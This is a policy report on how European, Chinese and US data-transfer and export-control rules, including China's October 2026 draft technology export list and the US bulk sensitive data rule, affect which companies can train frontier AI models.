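The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) sets out three criteria. First, the exporter's handling of the data must fall under the GDPR. Second, the exporter must send the data, or otherwise make it available, to another organisation, the importer. Third, the importer must be outside the EEA. If any criterion is not met, Chapter V of the GDPR does not apply, according to JD Supra's *EDPB Adopts Draft Guidelines*.

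Someone who gives their own data directly to a foreign company is not an exporter in this sense. In the EDPB's example, a woman in Italy enters her name and address on a foreign shop's website to order a dress. This is not a transfer, but the shop must still follow the rest of the GDPR because it targets customers in the EU.

Scraping does not quite fit this example. A crawler copies pages from a website, and the people described on them may not know about it. The website's owner makes the data available but is probably not exporting it, judging by a 2003 Court of Justice ruling on a similar question. The case concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about fellow parishioners online. The court held that loading personal data onto a page hosted in the EU was not a transfer to other countries, even though people there could read it. The ruling predates the GDPR,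 but its logic probably survives, because otherwise almost every European website that mentions a person would need safeguards for every country in the world.

Chapter V probably doesn't apply to a laboratory in California or Hangzhou that crawls European pages with its own machines, but it can apply when a European organisation gives the laboratory the data.

| How the data reaches a developer abroad | Is it a transfer under Chapter V? |
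|---|---|
| The developer's crawler copies public European pages | Probably not |
| A European types a question into a chatbot run directly from abroad | No, at this first step |
| A European subsidiary passes users' posts to its foreign parent | Yes |
| A European publisher licenses a personal archive to the developer | Yes |
| Staff of a foreign affiliate read records stored in Europe | Yes |

This makes it hard to use the law to decide who trains. A publisher that negotiates a licence has to assess foreign surveillance law, while a developer that copies the public version without asking probably does not. Chapter V is also most effective when regulators can punish a European company, which favours developers with no office in Europe.

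The rest of the GDPR can still apply to scraping. A foreign developer that offers services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there, needs a lawful basis for using their data and must respect their rights. But enforcing these rules from Europe is difficult. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of scraped photographs. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it.

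### Meta's training on European posts

Meta has a large European business, and regulators delayed its use of European data for training. In May 2024 the company told users that from 26 June it would train AI on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. The DPC asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan.

The dispute concerned Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and the right to object in Article 21. Meta relied on its "legitimate interests" and offered users an objection form, while noyb said Meta needed to ask for their consent first. Chapter V's transfer rules did not prevent the training, since Meta had been sending the same posts to the United States under the Data Privacy Framework since 2023. The same questions would have come up if Meta had planned to train in Dublin.

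In December 2024 the EDPB accepted in an opinion that legitimate interests could justify AI training in some circumstances. Meta announced a revised plan in April 2025, with clearer notices and an easier objection form. A German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to stop the plan, but the court refused on 23 May, and Meta began training on the posts four days later. The dispute had delayed the training by eleven months.

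During those months Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and then Llama 4. European posts were not necessary for training a large model, though they might have improved the models' grasp of local slang and current affairs, as Meta argued. DeepSeek, which has no social network, overtook Llama 3.1 on most standard benchmarks in December 2024.

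Elon Musk's social network X had a similar experience. In August 2024 the DPC went to court over X's use of European posts to train the Grok models, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August. Musk's AI company still released Grok 3, a near-frontier model, in February 2025.

### Italy and Berlin against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in Europe in January 2025. Italy's privacy regulator asked what personal data the company collected, where it stored the data and what it had used for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores.

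The Berlin regulator acted more slowly. On 6 May it asked DeepSeek to withdraw its German apps, stop sending data to China or meet the legal requirements for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. The regulator said that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by companies in China, and that DeepSeek had offered no convincing evidence of equivalent protection (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The Edge Singapore reported that the regulator chose not to fine the company because it could not have enforced the penalty in China.

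Instead, on 27 June it reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report such content to a platform and leaves the platform to decide what to do. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questioned whether app stores should have to judge complicated privacy disputes. The app was still available in August. Google said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

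Berlin's legal case also depends on what counts as a transfer. DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so its German users give their data directly to a company in China, and the EDPB does not consider that a transfer. According to the press release, DeepSeek then passes the data to Chinese processors, and this is presumably the step that breaches Article 46. A company that kept all the data on its own servers might avoid Chapter V, though not the rest of the GDPR.

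Both regulators could restrict what DeepSeek offered in their own countries, but they could not control its training. The company trains in China and says it makes little use of user input, only part of which comes from Italians and Germans. It trained V4 after the two actions. It also publishes its weights, so a German company can run a DeepSeek model on its own computers without sending anything to China.

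### The effect on who trains

No developer is publicly known to have failed to train a frontier model because of Chapter V, or to have moved a training run to Europe to comply with it. Companies seldom explain such decisions in public, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed, such as a laboratory dropping a European dataset on its lawyers' advice. But a developer's failure to produce a frontier model would be hard to overlook, and American and Chinese developers have released several generations of frontier models since *Schrems II*.

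The rules have changed where companies store some data. In 2025 OpenAI began offering business customers data storage in Europe, which helps those customers meet their legal obligations. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, so storing it in Europe has little effect on who trains frontier models.

The TikTok case could matter more in future, because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is one of China's leading AI developers. An enforceable order would stop its engineers in China from accessing European users' videos and messages. However, there is no public evidence that ByteDance has trained its general models on this data, and it could instead use data from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which has hundreds of millions of users. Enforcement has also been as slow as in India. The DPC opened its first inquiry in September 2021 and still had no order in force in the summer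 of 2026.

A ruling against the Data Privacy Framework would affect more developers at once. American laboratories that could no longer justify sending European users' conversations to the United States would have to leave them out of training or train on them in Europe. The EDPB said in its December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. If a laboratory trained in Europe, exporting the weights to the United States could therefore count as a transfer too. Most laboratories would find it simpler to leave out the European conversations and use those of their American, Indian and Brazilian customers.

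## China's data export reviews and its 2026 draft technology export list

A Chinese company must involve the government before sending a lot of personal data abroad. A European company makes its own assessment and may hear from a regulator years later. China wrote its rules to protect privacy and state security. In 2026 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began to think about AI in similar terms, and reportedly asked leading developers about keeping key training data in the country. The draft export list it published in October covers models, agents and chips, but almost nothing on data.

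### Three routes abroad

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, sets out three routes for sending personal data abroad. The strictest is a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company submits its own risk assessment and its agreement with the recipient. The CAC then reviews the purpose and volume of the transfer, the sensitivity of the data and the law in the destination country. It normally has 45 working days to decide, and an approval lasts three years.

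A company with less data to send can sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient and file it with the CAC's provincial branch. The contract resembles the EU's standard clauses, but European companies don't have to file theirs. The remaining route is certification by an approved body, which suits multinationals that regularly send data between their own offices. Detailed rules for certification took effect only in January 2026.

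The CAC relaxed the system on 22 March 2024. Until then, a company that sent even a few employee records abroad needed a contract or a certificate, and one that had sent data on 100,000 people since the start of the previous year needed a security assessment. The thresholds are now much higher. MOFCOM (2025) also includes them in a list for credit-reporting companies.

| What a company sends abroad in a calendar year | What it needs |
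|---|---|
| Any "important data" | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on more than 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data on more than 10,000 people | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal data on up to 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | Nothing |

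Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules, but some transfers need no procedure, such as airline bookings or the staff records that an employer needs to manage its workforce. A company also needs no procedure to return personal data that it received from abroad for processing, as long as it has added no Chinese personal data or important data. A foreign developer could therefore pay a Chinese company to label its data and then get the data back.

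An AI developer exporting user data would soon pass the upper thresholds. The logs of any popular Chinese chatbot cover far more than a million people and include details about users' health and finances, which Chinese law treats as sensitive. Public web pages largely fall outside the system, as they probably do under the EU's transfer rules. But much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where foreign crawlers cannot easily reach it.

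### Important data and Tesla's driving videos

The Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by its value to the state, whether or not it concerns identifiable people. "Important data" is data that could harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or destroyed. The law requires stricter control of "core data", a higher category for matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy.

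These definitions could cover almost anything, and for years companies had to guess whether their data counted as "important". Since March 2024, a company can assume that its data doesn't count unless the authorities have notified it or publicly announced that it does. Free-trade zones can also publish "negative lists" of the data that needs one of the three procedures, and companies in the zone can export other data without any of them.

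The Beijing zone's list already covered AI in August 2024. *千山叠璋，百川赴海* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a law firm's guide to the list, identifies 23 business scenarios and 198 data fields across five sectors, one of which is AI training data. Officials were therefore regulating exports of training data more than two years before the draft technology list, though only for organisations registered in the zone.

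The entries for the car industry show more clearly what officials worry about. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) includes traffic around military sites, traffic flows that reveal the state of the economy, and video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. The 2025 version adds data that could be combined and analysed to work out the details of a sensitive site. This test is much broader because records that look harmless individually may fail it in bulk.

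Such rules have constrained Tesla, which trains its driving software mainly on video from customers' cars and stores the video from its Chinese cars in China. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla send the training video abroad, and that the American government would not let it train in China. Tesla instead used simulation and public internet videos of Chinese streets. It released a driver-assistance update in China the next month, and early users filmed the software breaking traffic rules.

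Tesla thus lost access to data it had collected itself, and its substitute was quick and cheap but probably worse. The missing video covered one country's roads and did not stop Tesla from training its software for other markets.

### Approvals, refusals and penalties

By early 2025 the CAC had completed about 300 security assessments, and companies had filed more than 1,000 standard contracts. According to the CAC, by March 2025 it had assessed 44 applications to export important data and rejected 7 (15.9%). The 44 applications covered 509 items, of which it approved 325 (63.9%). It seems to have let many companies export part of what they asked for.

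These are small numbers for an economy the size of China's. Many companies probably never applied, either because they were below the thresholds or because they ignored the rules. The figures also don't show how many applications involved AI training.

Published penalties for illegal exports are rare. In September 2025 the police announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' data to France without using any of the three routes, but they did not publish an amount. Dior's customer data had leaked that May, and the authorities may have discovered the transfers only because of the leak. In a civil case in 2023, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an international hotel group to apologise to a guest, delete his data and pay him 20,000 yuan (about $2,800) for sending it to more recipients than his booking required. State media also reported in 2022 that the authorities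 had arrested employees of a Shanghai company who had collected railway signal data for a foreign client, but the suspected offence was supplying intelligence.

In July 2022 the CAC imposed China's largest data fine, 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), on the ride-hailing company Didi, a year after Didi listed its shares in New York. The violations the CAC described in detail mostly involved collecting too much personal data, including passengers' faces and screenshots from their phones. The CAC also accused Didi of creating serious security risks, but did not explain them. Because the fine was not for exporting data, it shows how heavily China can fine a company over data, but not how large a fine for an illegal export would be.

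The CAC also fined the academic database CNKI 50 million yuan in September 2023 over its handling of personal data. That spring, CNKI had told foreign universities that it would suspend their access to some of its material, including dissertations and conference papers, citing the data export rules. Dissertations are the kind of long expert text that AI developers want, and foreign developers could not easily replace the whole collection. But there is no sign that the loss held back any leading American laboratory. CNKI was also unwilling to help Chinese developers. In August 2024 it told the AI search company Metaso to stop showing its papers' titles and abstracts.

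### From Manus to the July consultations

By 2026 Chinese officials were more worried about losing AI companies than about customer records. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026 MOFCOM said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and investment. The authorities then reportedly stopped two of its founders from leaving China, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

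The Manus deal was awkward for regulators because little had visibly crossed the border. Engineers can take most of what they know to Singapore, and their company can rebuild its product there. New outbound investment rules, reported in June 2026, therefore cover "related data" and staff moves as well as money. AI-RADAR's *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Complicate AI Acquisitions* highlighted the consequences for buyers. The rules treat data as one part of a company that the state wants to keep intact, which makes more sense than restricting only the data when the people who built it can still leave.

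In July the *Financial Times* reported that MOFCOM was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about keeping key training data in China. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters itself reported that month on talks with the same companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

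According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been holding such talks privately since June and had not decided anything. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. An outright ban on releasing models would have been hard to reconcile with Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, which called for open source, openness and sharing.

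### The draft list of October 2026

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their proposal on 16 October 2026 as a revision of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. The catalogue dates from 2001, and the July 2025 revision was its fourth, according to JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency.

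An earlier revision of the catalogue affected an AI business. In August 2020, while the American government was trying to force a sale of TikTok, MOFCOM added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, so a sale that included TikTok's algorithm needed Beijing's permission. When TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture in January 2026, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the venture.

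The official announcement, reproduced in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), proposes 40 additions, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict 26. They group the AI entries under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the thresholds from the annex, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from a state newspaper, describes several further entries. These are the main ones:

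| AI technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service | Ban |
| High-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Ban |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Ban |
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten | Licence |
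| Advanced agents, with thresholds of 20 steps per task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools | Licence |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Licence |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips | Licence |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Voiceprint recognition | Licence |

A model needs to meet only one of the three tests for large models. The draft names no models, but Chan (2026) points out in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and roughly 10²⁵ training operations, is below both numerical thresholds, so it would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

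The ranking test will keep up with the frontier better than the fixed numbers, which will soon cover ordinary models unless the ministries update them. But a developer could wait a few months for rivals to push its model out of the top ten, then export it without a licence if it was small enough to pass the other tests.

### Are datasets on the list?

The draft does not appear to control datasets themselves. Its AI categories are all technologies, and training data comes up in the ban on exporting large models trained on core data. If the July consultations were about keeping training corpora in China, the draft does not include that idea in that form.

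English-language reports made the ban on these models sound wider than it is. Global Times described the data as "national key sensitive data" and Chan as "sensitive national data". The Chinese term is 核心数据, or "core data", which the Data Security Law places above "important data". Core data would not normally include web pages, novels or the chat logs of a consumer app. A developer could train a model on all of these without falling under the ban, though the model might still need a licence because of its size or rank.

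The ban closes a gap in the older rules. Without it, a company that could not export core data could train a model on that data at home and sell the model abroad, and the buyer might then extract some of the data. Inspectors cannot tell from examining a computing cluster what data a developer used, so officials enforcing the ban would have to rely on the developer's records, on informants, or on the state bodies that hold the core data and know whom they gave it to.

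Datasets could still fall under the list indirectly. Global Times refers to the "core technologies" of the prohibited models, and officials might argue that a carefully constructed training set is part of that technology. The argument would be weak for a scraped corpus but more plausible for the graded tasks used to train an advanced agent. For now, a company that sends a dataset abroad mainly has to deal with the CAC and its three routes.

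### Exemptions and registration

The proposed controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases of restricted technology would need a licence, but MOFCOM promises to grant it automatically. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the same easy treatment would apply to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chips that they have made abroad, and joint research using foreign resources.

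Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. MOFCOM does not regard this as exporting the model, because the technology stays in China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers would count as an export. A developer that installed the model on its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

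The ministry's statement on API access refers specifically to models in the restricted category. A model trained on core data is in the prohibited category, and the list's entry for it describes a model "offered as a service", so its developer could not safely assume that foreign customers may use it online. This gives Chinese developers a reason not to train a model on core data if they hope to sell it abroad.

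One part of the draft took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, including exports they had started but not finished. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, technology, use and expected price.

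Registration gives officials a record of who is sending what to whom, which they have never had for most AI exports. It is not a licence, and the announcement does not require exporters to wait for approval. According to Token Runner, the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The change-of-control rule would also cover a deal like the purchase of Manus, at least if the technology was still in China when the buyer took over.

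The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. They had not published an amended draft or a final list when Token Runner checked on 28 October. The registration duty continues until a final list takes effect.

### The ministry's reasons and the doubts about them

MOFCOM defends the controls mainly on safety grounds. It says criminals or hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack power grids, government systems or the armed forces, and that controls will help keep AI under human control. It describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ministry also says it consulted research institutes, industry associations and major companies before publishing the draft. It says it will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated.

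The safety argument fits the entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities. It is less convincing for chip packaging or for a rule that covers models because they rank in the top ten, which look more like attempts to protect an industrial lead. Cui Fan, a trade professor who defended the draft in Global Times, said it would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. The API exemption also weakens the safety argument, since a foreign attacker can misuse a model through an API without having its weights, though the developer can watch for such misuse and cut the attacker off.

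Outside analysts disagreed about the motive. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the draft could be a response to Western sovereignty requirements on AI and other technologies. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought the draft showed how fragile the US-China trade truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. It also quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who stressed that in most cases an export control is not a ban.

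### Who would feel the controls

The draft would do little to hinder foreign developers who want Chinese data, and the older data rules have not stopped them from building frontier models. American companies built the leading models without lawful bulk access to Chinese platforms' user data. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so they also have less reason to build models that understand its slang and bureaucracy. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, found that even China's own developers are short of training data, and that much of the existing data is scattered and low quality.

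The Chinese government is trying to fix that shortage at home. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions that would apply China's system of data property rights to AI's use of data, according to Jiemian's *国家数据局：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用* (2026). The draft contains twelve measures, according to Sina's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). Such measures could help Chinese developers more than an export ban would. Like localization in Russia and India, a ban would not by itself give developers access to anything.

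Export controls may matter more for specialised data. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, and records from its factories could be valuable for training robots elsewhere. Tesla's difficulties suggest that the existing rules can hold back a foreign company that needs data from Chinese streets or factories. If robotics became central to frontier AI, officials could expand the category of important data without waiting for MOFCOM's list.

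Foreign buyers of Chinese AI companies face a more immediate obstacle, since they now have to expect registration, a possible licence requirement and perhaps a veto. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, said registration could affect investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology contracts. Foreign companies that build on Chinese open models also face less certainty, because a ministry that grants licences automatically can stop doing so. Gradient Flow had already advised them in July to keep a backup supplier.

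The draft would affect Chinese developers who train abroad less than the existing data rules do. They can expect automatic licences for sending technology to computing centres they have built and run themselves. That wording does not obviously cover capacity they rent in a foreign company's data centre, although joint research there might qualify. Their training data needs separate clearance from the CAC if it contains important data or enough personal data. An engineer who carries training data to Malaysia on hard drives may not have sought that clearance.

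## The US rule on bulk sensitive personal data

Since 8 April 2025, the US Department of Justice's Data Security Program has barred American companies from selling large sets of Americans' health records, location histories or other sensitive personal data to buyers in China and five other countries. The department's *Data Security* page calls the rules "effectively export controls", and they work more like China's technology catalogue than like a privacy law. A sale is illegal even if the buyer promises to protect the data or the people described in it consent. The department refused to add an exemption for consent, arguing that people's individual choices to share data had helped to create the danger.

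### An emergency power and its limits

President Joe Biden ordered the program in Executive Order 14117, signed on 28 February 2024. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The act lets a president who has declared a national emergency prohibit or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Department of Justice (2025) wrote the detailed rules, which are Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

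IEEPA does not let a president block personal communications or "informational materials" such as publications, films and photographs, so the department could not have used it to stop a publisher from licensing a news archive to DeepSeek. The department reads this exception narrowly, as protecting only expressive works that already exist when the parties make their deal. On that reading, the exception does not cover technical data or a dataset that the seller makes to the buyer's specifications.

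The executive order raises two concerns about AI. Foreign governments could use AI to search large datasets for people to blackmail or spy on, and they could use the data to build better AI, which would then make the data easier to exploit. A House committee had already voiced the second concern in 2023, when it said that China's Communist Party collects data on Americans "to advance its AI goals", according to the Department of Justice fact sheet *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks*.

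But most of the department's evidence is about espionage. In one example, journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points from a data broker and used them to trace tens of thousands of military and national security officials to their homes and workplaces. The department therefore chose which data to control based on how a foreign government could use it against Americans, and an AI developer would rank the same data very differently.

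### Who counts as a covered buyer

The six "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", which are foreign companies and individuals with close ties to these countries. A foreign company is a covered person if it is registered or has its main place of business in one of the six, or if a country of concern or other covered persons own at least 50% of it. A foreign individual is a covered person if they live mainly in one of the six, or work for one of their governments or for a covered company. The Attorney General can add others by name.

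Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Russian who lives in France is not a covered person unless their employment makes them one, and a Chinese engineer in California counts as a US person.

The ownership test follows chains of companies. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, someone living in China owns 50% of company A. Company A owns all of companies B and C, which own 20% and 30% of company D. B and C are covered persons, and their stakes add up to 50%, so D is one too. The investor's own economic share of D is much smaller:

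0.50 × (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.25, or 25%

The test can therefore cover a company mostly owned by people outside the six countries. But it doesn't cover a company in which Chinese investors hold 49%, however much influence they have, unless the Attorney General designates it.

The exception for American subsidiaries matters more for AI. An American company is a US person even if a Chinese parent owns all of it. It can buy American data as freely as its competitors can, provided it does not sell the data to its parent or give covered persons access in other ways the rule forbids.

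### How much data is bulk

The program covers six types of sensitive personal data. It generally applies only to "bulk" amounts, meaning data on more than a set number of Americans or their devices over the previous 12 months.

| Type of data | Bulk means more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three related types of biological data (epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic) | 1,000 people |
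| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location data accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

An identifier usually counts only when the data links it to another one, such as a name to a passport number or an advertising ID to an email address. A list of only names, street addresses and phone numbers does not count. If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies to the whole set.

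The rule covers two kinds of data in any quantity, because they could expose government work. One is precise location data from listed areas around sensitive sites. The other is sensitive data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government employees or contractors.

The department set the thresholds by order of magnitude and said that nobody had given it evidence for choosing one number over another. They are low for AI training, since a medical developer would normally want records on far more than 10,000 patients. China also uses a threshold of 10,000 people for sensitive data, but a company that exceeds it there has to apply for a security assessment, while in the United States it loses the right to sell the data.

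The thresholds apply even if the data is anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted, because a government with other datasets to compare it against may be able to work out who the people are. The department added that even data that identifies nobody can reveal the weaknesses of a population. The American rule is stricter on this point than the GDPR, which does not cover truly anonymous data. This matters for AI because hospitals and data companies usually remove names before they sell records for research or product development.

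### Bans, conditions and penalties

The rule prohibits data brokerage with a covered person. Data brokerage includes any sale, licence or similar commercial deal that transfers data to someone who did not collect it from the people concerned, so a hospital that sells its own patients' records is engaged in it. The rule also prohibits any covered deal that gives a covered person access to bulk genomic or related biological data, or to human samples from which someone could derive it.

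Three other types of deal are "restricted", meaning they are legal under certain conditions. These are agreements with vendors or employees, and investments that give the investor some influence or access. For example, an American bank might hire a data scientist in China to build an AI assistant and let them download customers' financial records. The bank could do this only if it followed security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

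CISA's requirements combine ordinary security measures, such as access controls, with steps that protect the data itself. A company can mask or aggregate the data, encrypt it and keep the keys away from covered persons, use other privacy-enhancing techniques, or deny access altogether. It must also undergo annual audits and keep its records for ten years. Under these conditions, an engineer in China could still work on a model's code but normally could not read the identifiable data.

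The rule has eleven groups of exemptions, including those for ordinary financial services, telecommunications, clinical trials and routine administration within a corporate group. It does not regulate research partnerships in which nobody pays or receives anything of value. An American researcher can therefore exchange data with a colleague in China for a joint paper, but may not accept a grant from a Chinese university in return for the same data.

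When the rule came out, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so a company could owe $100 million for an illegal sale worth $50 million. Wilful violations can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Executives probably fear the prison term more than the civil penalty. None of the Russian, Indian or European measures against large companies described above put individual managers at comparable risk.

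The Department of Justice expected the rule to affect about 4,500 companies, about 3,000 of them in data brokerage. It estimated that complying would cost a small company $32,380 a year and the largest $400,460. It noted that sales to countries of concern seemed to be a small part of the US data trade, so most sellers could comply without losing much business.

### Resale through other countries

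A company in Singapore can still buy the health records of 50,000 Americans, but the American seller's contract must forbid the buyer to sell or license the same data to a country of concern or a covered person. A seller that learns of or suspects a breach of this clause has 14 days to report it. The department expected 300 to 450 such reports a year.

The department's suggested contract wording goes further than the rule requires. It gives the foreign buyer a "non-transferable, revocable license" and also forbids the buyer to let others resell the data to covered persons (reproduced in Troutman, 2025). A seller who uses this wording can object if the data passes through a second foreign company on its way to China. The clause the rule requires does not clearly prevent such a transfer.

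The rule also bans any transaction meant to evade it, and the Department of Justice gives examples. An American broker may not invite a customer who lives in China to the United States and hand over the data there, even though the customer counts as a US person during the visit. An American subsidiary of a Chinese company may not hire a foreign shell company that it knows will pass the work and the data to the Chinese parent. Foreign companies also break the rule if they cause an American company to violate it.

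A Chinese developer could not use its own subsidiary in Singapore as the buyer, because the ownership test makes that subsidiary a covered person. It would need an independent company willing to take the risk. That company could evade the rule fairly easily by lying to the seller. The seller has to make reasonable checks, but it is generally not liable if the buyer deceives it, and it can report only what it finds out. American officials could not tell from a hard drive in Singapore that someone had copied it.

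An honest intermediary can also give people in China access without reselling anything. In another of the department's examples, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud provider, which hires database managers who live in a country of concern. If nobody set this up to evade the rule, neither the storage contract nor the employment contracts violate it. The compulsory resale clause has the same weakness because it covers data brokerage, a term defined to leave out employees and vendors. The Singaporean buyer could let contractors in Shanghai read the health records without breaching the clause.

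The thresholds leave another opening because officials apply them separately to each pair of seller and buyer. Suppose a Chinese company buys health records on 9,000 patients from each of 20 unconnected American hospitals:

20 hospitals × 9,000 patients = 180,000 patients

Each sale is below the 10,000 threshold. If the buyer deliberately split its purchases to stay under that limit, the ban on evasion would apply, but no single hospital would see the pattern. The department could find it only by comparing sales that the hospitals have no duty to report.

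### AI models that reveal their training data

Several of the department's AI examples show how it would treat a model trained on controlled data. In one, an American company runs a self-driving platform that records where its cars go. The rule prohibits the company from licensing this data to its Chinese parent to help develop AI. China likewise would not let Tesla send driving video abroad.

In one example in section 202.301, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot in the United States on bulk sensitive data. The chatbot can reproduce some of the health data in response to certain prompts, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The department treats the subscription as a prohibited sale of the underlying health data because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could extract it.

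In this example, the American subsidiary may legally train the chatbot on the records at home. The rule applies only when the subsidiary gives a covered person a way to obtain them. If the subsidiary could ensure that the chatbot never revealed the records, the parent could apparently license the chatbot and benefit from what it had learned from them. China's draft list is stricter, since its ban on exporting models trained on core data applies whether or not anyone can extract the data.

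The chatbot example probably does not cover a model whose weights are free to download. Data brokerage requires payment or something else of value, and a free download involves neither. A developer could therefore publish a model that reveals health records, and covered persons could download it. Other American laws might still make the publication illegal.

Processing can also turn public material into controlled data. In another example, an American company collects public photographs from social media and converts them into face scans to train facial-recognition software. The department treats the scans as biometric identifiers, even though the photographs are public. If the company hires a project manager in China to look after more than 1,000 people's scans, it has to follow the security requirements.

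### Three datasets offered to a Chinese developer

Section 202.249's definition of sensitive personal data excludes data that does not relate to an individual, even if it is a trade secret. It also excludes data that is lawfully available to the public in government records or widely distributed media, along with the personal communications and informational materials that IEEPA protects. Three datasets that an American company might offer to a developer in Hangzhou illustrate the effect.

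The first is a cleaned web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. It contains millions of names, email addresses and personal stories, some of them about illness or debt. But almost all of this was already lawfully public, so the company can sell the corpus. The company would have to be more careful with stolen material that ended up online, because it is not lawfully public. An example is a leaked file of usernames and passwords for more than 100,000 people. The developer could also collect the pages itself. The department has said it may write further rules on scraping, but this rule does not cover it.

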